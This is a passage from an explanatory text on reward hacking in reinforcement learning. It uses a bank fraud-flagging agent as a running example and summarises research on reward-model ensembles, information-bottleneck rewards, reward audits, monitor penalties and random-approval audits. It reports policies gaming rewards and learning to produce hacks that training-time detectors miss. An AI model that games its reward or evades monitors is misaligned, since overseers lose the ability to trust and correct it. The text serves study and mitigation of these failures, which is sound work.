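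A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features from a known list, with unknown weights. It did best when the list was right and worse when the true reward contained features missing from it. A bank that listed false alarms as a feature could get some protection without knowing how much weight to give them, but if it left them out, it would be using the variant under the conditions where it did worse.

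### Taking a cautious score from several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy that exploits one of them will often fail to convince the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting points and data orders. They combined the scores in three ways. One used the average, one used the lowest score, and one subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

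$$R=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

Suppose four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. The average is 3, the lowest score is 2, and with $\lambda=0.5$ the adjusted score is 1. If all five models give a second answer 2.5 points, it ranks below the first by average but above it by lowest score and by adjusted score.

The experiment followed Gao's design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In one version, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, using the ensemble's average score led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but using either of the cautious scores did not. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

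Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Cautious scores alone reduced it, and adding a KL penalty with a strength of 0.01 ended it without notably reducing performance. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times as strong to end overoptimisation, and the policy then performed much worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, obtained less favourable results with human labels. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two tasks. Models from the same pretraining run shared more errors and tended to overrate each other's choices.

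Ensembles of reward models did better than single models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did best. Some exploits remained because every member gave them high scores. Summaries were too short when policies were trained for factuality and too long when they were trained for quality, and assistants overused stock formats. All the reward models were trained on the same comparisons, so a pattern in that data could cause the same error in all of them.

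The theory of Monteiro Paes and colleagues fits both experiments. If the members' errors are unbiased, a policy trained on a growing ensemble approaches the one that the true reward would produce. If the members share a bias, it approaches the one that the biased reward would produce. Averaging 16 models reduces the standard deviation of independent errors from 2 points to 0.5 but leaves a shared error of 2 points unchanged. With $\beta=1$, that shared error multiplies the odds of the overrated answer by 7.4.

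In Liu and colleagues' chatbot comparison, an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward, and its worst-case reward was lower than their own method's.

Whether using several reward models stops an agent from flagging every payment depends on why the reward lacks a penalty for false alarms. If five models all score a false alarm at zero and a caught fraud at one, they never disagree, so the lowest score and the adjusted score equal the average, and flagging everything still earns the most. If the models learned from ratings with no false alarms, they might disagree about ordinary payments, which would discourage the agent from flagging them. But adding more models trained on the same ratings would not show how much harm a false alarm does.

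### Correcting what the reward model has learned

Retraining the reward model on human ratings of the current policy's outputs can provide information that an ensemble lacks about the behaviour that the model's earlier errors encouraged. This retraining made reward models more robust in the four-round experiment on iterated training.

Fresh labels should work unusually well against over-flagging, because false alarms are so common once it begins. Suppose the policy flags everything, and investigators check a random 500 of its flags by contacting the customers. On average, they find less than one fraud and more than 499 false alarms. If they rate the false alarms as harmful, the next reward model learns the penalty for false alarms that the current one lacks. Investigators who checked only the flags with the highest risk scores would see mostly real fraud and might conclude that the policy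 worked.

Information-bottleneck models try to learn less from the labels they already have. Miao and colleagues built a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into an internal representation $Z$ before scoring it. Training keeps information in $Z$ that helps to predict people's choices and removes other information about the response. In outline, with $I$ for mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), it maximises

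$$I(Z;\text{choice})-\eta\, I(Z;\text{response})$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the compression. The aim is to remove features such as length when they do not reflect what people value.

Hacked responses lie far from the starting policy's responses in this representation, so the researchers also penalised that distance during reinforcement learning. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, InfoRM did better than a standard reward model, and the distance penalty improved the results further. Miao and colleagues also report the share of responses that are statistical outliers, which developers can use to decide when to stop training. At their suggested cut-off of 0.01, about 1% of unhacked responses would count as outliers if the representation followed a normal distribution, so a rise in the share is more informative than any single outlier.

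Compression can't remove a misleading feature that predicts the labels. If people choose longer answers for their length, length helps predict their choices, so training favors keeping it. Compression also can't add a missing fact. If every rated flag caught a fraud, information about false alarms doesn't help predict the ratings, and the bottleneck may discard it. The distance penalty could still restrain the policy if the bank's existing system rarely flagged ordinary payments, for the same reason that a KL penalty could.

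Another approach is to audit what a policy has already learned. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes the PRIME researchers, compared a language model's answers before and after preference training. The team trained a new network to pick out the later model's answer from a set of the earlier model's answers, and used the network's scores as a reconstruction of the reward that the training had instilled. A second network then split each score into contributions from separate features that a person could inspect, such as length or refusal.

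The researchers used a small set of known hacks to find the features responsible for hacking, selecting those that raised the reward on these examples by at least two standard deviations more than usual. They could then retrain the policy without these features, subtract them as a penalty, or limit their total contribution. Another method trained the policy on its own answers that had scored well for legitimate reasons.

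The reconstructed rewards correlated with the original ones at 0.89 or higher, and the selected features identified hacked outputs with more than 90% precision. The repairs reduced hacking while keeping the model's other abilities within 3% of their earlier level. The tests covered three known kinds of hacking, including long-windedness and excessive refusal. The method needs examples of a hack to trace the features behind it, so these results do not measure how well the method would find an unfamiliar hack.

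An audit of the fraud agent would probably find a large reward for flagging ordinary payments. If that reward were removed, flagging and passing these payments would earn the same reward, so it is better to penalize flagging them. The auditor would then have to set the size of the penalty, which again requires deciding how harmful a false alarm is.

### Penalising hacking during training

Developers can also run a detector during training and take away reward when it finds a hack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming, medical questions and short biographies. Some detectors were language models that read the answers, and others read the policy's internal activity.

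With simple penalties on the programming task, most runs still ended in hacking because the policy learned to produce hacks that the detector missed. A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it would be. Simulated detectors that made random mistakes and had 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real detectors that were at least as accurate. Random mistakes, unlike a consistent blind spot, have no pattern that a policy can learn to exploit.

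The same contrast appears in the fraud case. Suppose a monitor recognises 90% of false alarms, deducts 0.05 points for each one it recognises, and never mistakes a caught fraud for a false alarm. If its misses are random, the average penalty is 0.045 points, the flagging threshold is 4.3%, and the best policy is still the good detector. If an equally accurate monitor instead misses every false alarm in one tenth of the transactions, such as payments from certain countries, the best policy flags that entire tenth, and the bank's costs rise from 10,015 to about 151,000.

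Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more often but also encouraged evasion. Twelve of the study's 670 training runs collapsed into useless answers, all on the programming task. Wong and colleagues attribute two collapses to a partial-credit reward and the other ten to the detectors. In a typical case, the detector penalised most attempts at a problem but missed a few worthless answers. Those answers scored better than the rest of their group, so training made them more common.

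Many of the penalties in such runs fell on honest answers. The researchers usually set the detectors to flag about 5% of honest answers in a test set, but the rate could be much higher in training. In one run, a sensitive detector initially flagged about 60% of the answers, though none was a hack. The policy never began to hack, but it learned to avoid the detector, which then caught 48% of hacks from other runs, down from 89%. A hack detector therefore also has to be judged by its false alarms, since one that flagged every answer would catch every hack.

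Including easier problems reduced the share of unmonitored programming runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%, probably because honest attempts earned reward more often. In the biography task, a more capable judge, a lower threshold and easier problems together reduced hacking by 86 percentage points, while the detector that read internal activity reduced it by only 9. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. A detector may also cover only the hacks its designers thought of. In the PRIME experiments, models moved to an exploit that remained open when the researchers closed two others.

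To penalise the right flags, a monitor for over-flagging must also distinguish false alarms from caught fraud, which is the fraud system's own task. It can do this better than the policy only if it has information the policy lacked, such as a customer's reply or a later chargeback.

### Repairing the fraud reward

A bank can correct for the missing term by penalizing each false alarm, requiring a minimum precision or limiting the number of alerts. It can also approve a small random share of suspect payments to learn whether they were fraudulent. The table shows the effect of these measures on the European data. Each row gives the policy that earns the most for caught fraud under that row's rule, along with any penalty in points. Fraud counts are rounded to whole numbers.

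| Rule | Flagged | Frauds caught | False alarms | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for detection alone | 284,807 | 492 | 284,315 | 1,421,575 |
| Price of 0.05 per false alarm | 437 | 394 | 43 | 10,015 |
| Precision of at least 50% | 806 | 403 | 403 | 10,891 |
| At most 500 alerts | 500 | 396 | 104 | 10,165 |
| At most 5,000 alerts | 5,000 | 448 | 4,552 | 27,176 |
| Detection alone, 2% random approvals | 279,111 | 482 | 278,629 | 1,394,128 |
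| Price of 0.05, 2% random approvals | 428 | 386 | 42 | 10,799 |

The price works best here because it matches the bank's costs. It doesn't have to be exact, since any price between about 0.026 and 9.2 gives the same policy. The range is this wide only because the invented groups have very different risks. If risk varied smoothly, every change in the price would change some decisions.

A minimum precision stops the policy from flagging everything, but it lets good flags offset bad ones. Flagging only the riskiest group gives a precision of 90%, so the policy can add 369 transactions from the next group before average precision falls to 50%, even though only one in 40 of these is fraudulent. The extra flags catch about nine frauds and raise 360 false alarms, a net loss of 876. eBay's first reward avoided this by applying its limit to each decision instead of the average.

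An alert cap firmly limits the damage and requires knowing only how many cases investigators can handle, not an estimate of costs. But the reward still rises with every extra fraud caught, so the policy uses every alert the cap allows, whether or not the last ones are worthwhile. A cap of 5,000 alerts costs nearly three times as much as setting the right price on alerts. A low cap can also let too much fraud through during a wave of fraud. If the riskiest group doubled in size, a cap of 500 would let through 374 of its transactions, about 337 of them fraudulent, at a cost of 33,700. A cap therefore works better as a safeguard added to a price than as a substitute for one.

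All these rules assume that the bank learns which alarms were false. When it blocks payments, random approvals can provide that information. Suppose the bank lets through a share $q$ of the payments that the policy wants to block. Let $A$ be 1 for a payment in this sample and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 if it is genuine. The policy can then learn from the reward

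$$\hat r=\frac{A}{q}\,\big[\,Y-c\,(1-Y)\,\big]$$

Blocked payments outside the sample earn nothing, because their outcomes are unknown. To make up for this, each sampled outcome is given 50 times the weight when $q=2\%$. The average reward for trying to block a payment is therefore one point if it is fraudulent and $-c$ if it is genuine, the same as if the bank knew every outcome. But the weighting makes rewards much more variable, so training needs more data.

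The bottom rows of the table show that random approvals cost the bank least when it needs them most. If the policy flags every payment, approving a random 2% of them lets through about 10 frauds but spares about 5,686 honest customers, which saves the bank 27,447. If the policy is accurate, most of the approved payments are fraudulent, and the sample costs 784. Random approvals hardly reduce over-flagging unless the bank uses the outcomes to change the reward or the policy.

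A bank could sample only small payments to limit its losses, but it would then learn little about large ones. It also has to keep the sample random, because if staff release only the payments that look harmless, the bank again sees outcomes only for payments selected by the old system's judgement.

Deng studied how much evidence of this kind a bank needs before it lets a system act alone. In his scheme, analysts check a random sample of cases, and the system may approve or block automatically only where recent checks show an acceptable error rate. All other cases go to an analyst. In the simplest case, where the checks find no errors, the smallest sample that can establish an error rate below $\alpha$ is

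$$n=\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

rounded up, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of granting permission wrongly. With $\delta=5\%$, the bank needs 59 checks for a limit of 5%, 149 for a limit of 2% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Deng's method needs more than this because it tests many possible thresholds over many periods.

He simulated the scheme on existing datasets by revealing the known labels of the sampled cases. One dataset contained the online purchases that Mastercard had also used. With results arriving three days late, the share of cases in that dataset that people had to review depended on the audit rate as follows.

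| Share of cases in the random audit | Share that people review in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

The system needs enough audits to have the evidence to act alone, but too many take up the time that automation was supposed to save. With a 20% audit of the European card data, the system handled 67% of transactions automatically on average. This share ranged from about 33% to 96% depending on which transactions happened to be audited, because fraud is so rare that a few cases can decide the result.

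Nearly all of these automated decisions were approvals. Deng allowed automatic blocking only if at most 5% of the blocked payments were legitimate, and in the main tests on the two payment datasets the audits never justified it. The good detector would also miss this limit, because about 10% of its flags are false alarms. An agent that flags everything would miss it too, with 99.8% of its flags false. Its flags would go to analysts instead of stopping payments, which would protect customers better but overwhelm the analysts unless the bank also capped alerts.

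The simulation assumes that an analyst's check reveals the truth. In practice, an analyst may be unable to tell whether a payment is fraudulent. If the payment is approved, whether the cardholder disputes it provides further evidence, but chargebacks can take months. Deng found that with results only three days late, automation of the online purchases fell from 84% to 5% when he allowed for the possibility that the error rate was rising each day by 2.5% of its permitted limit.
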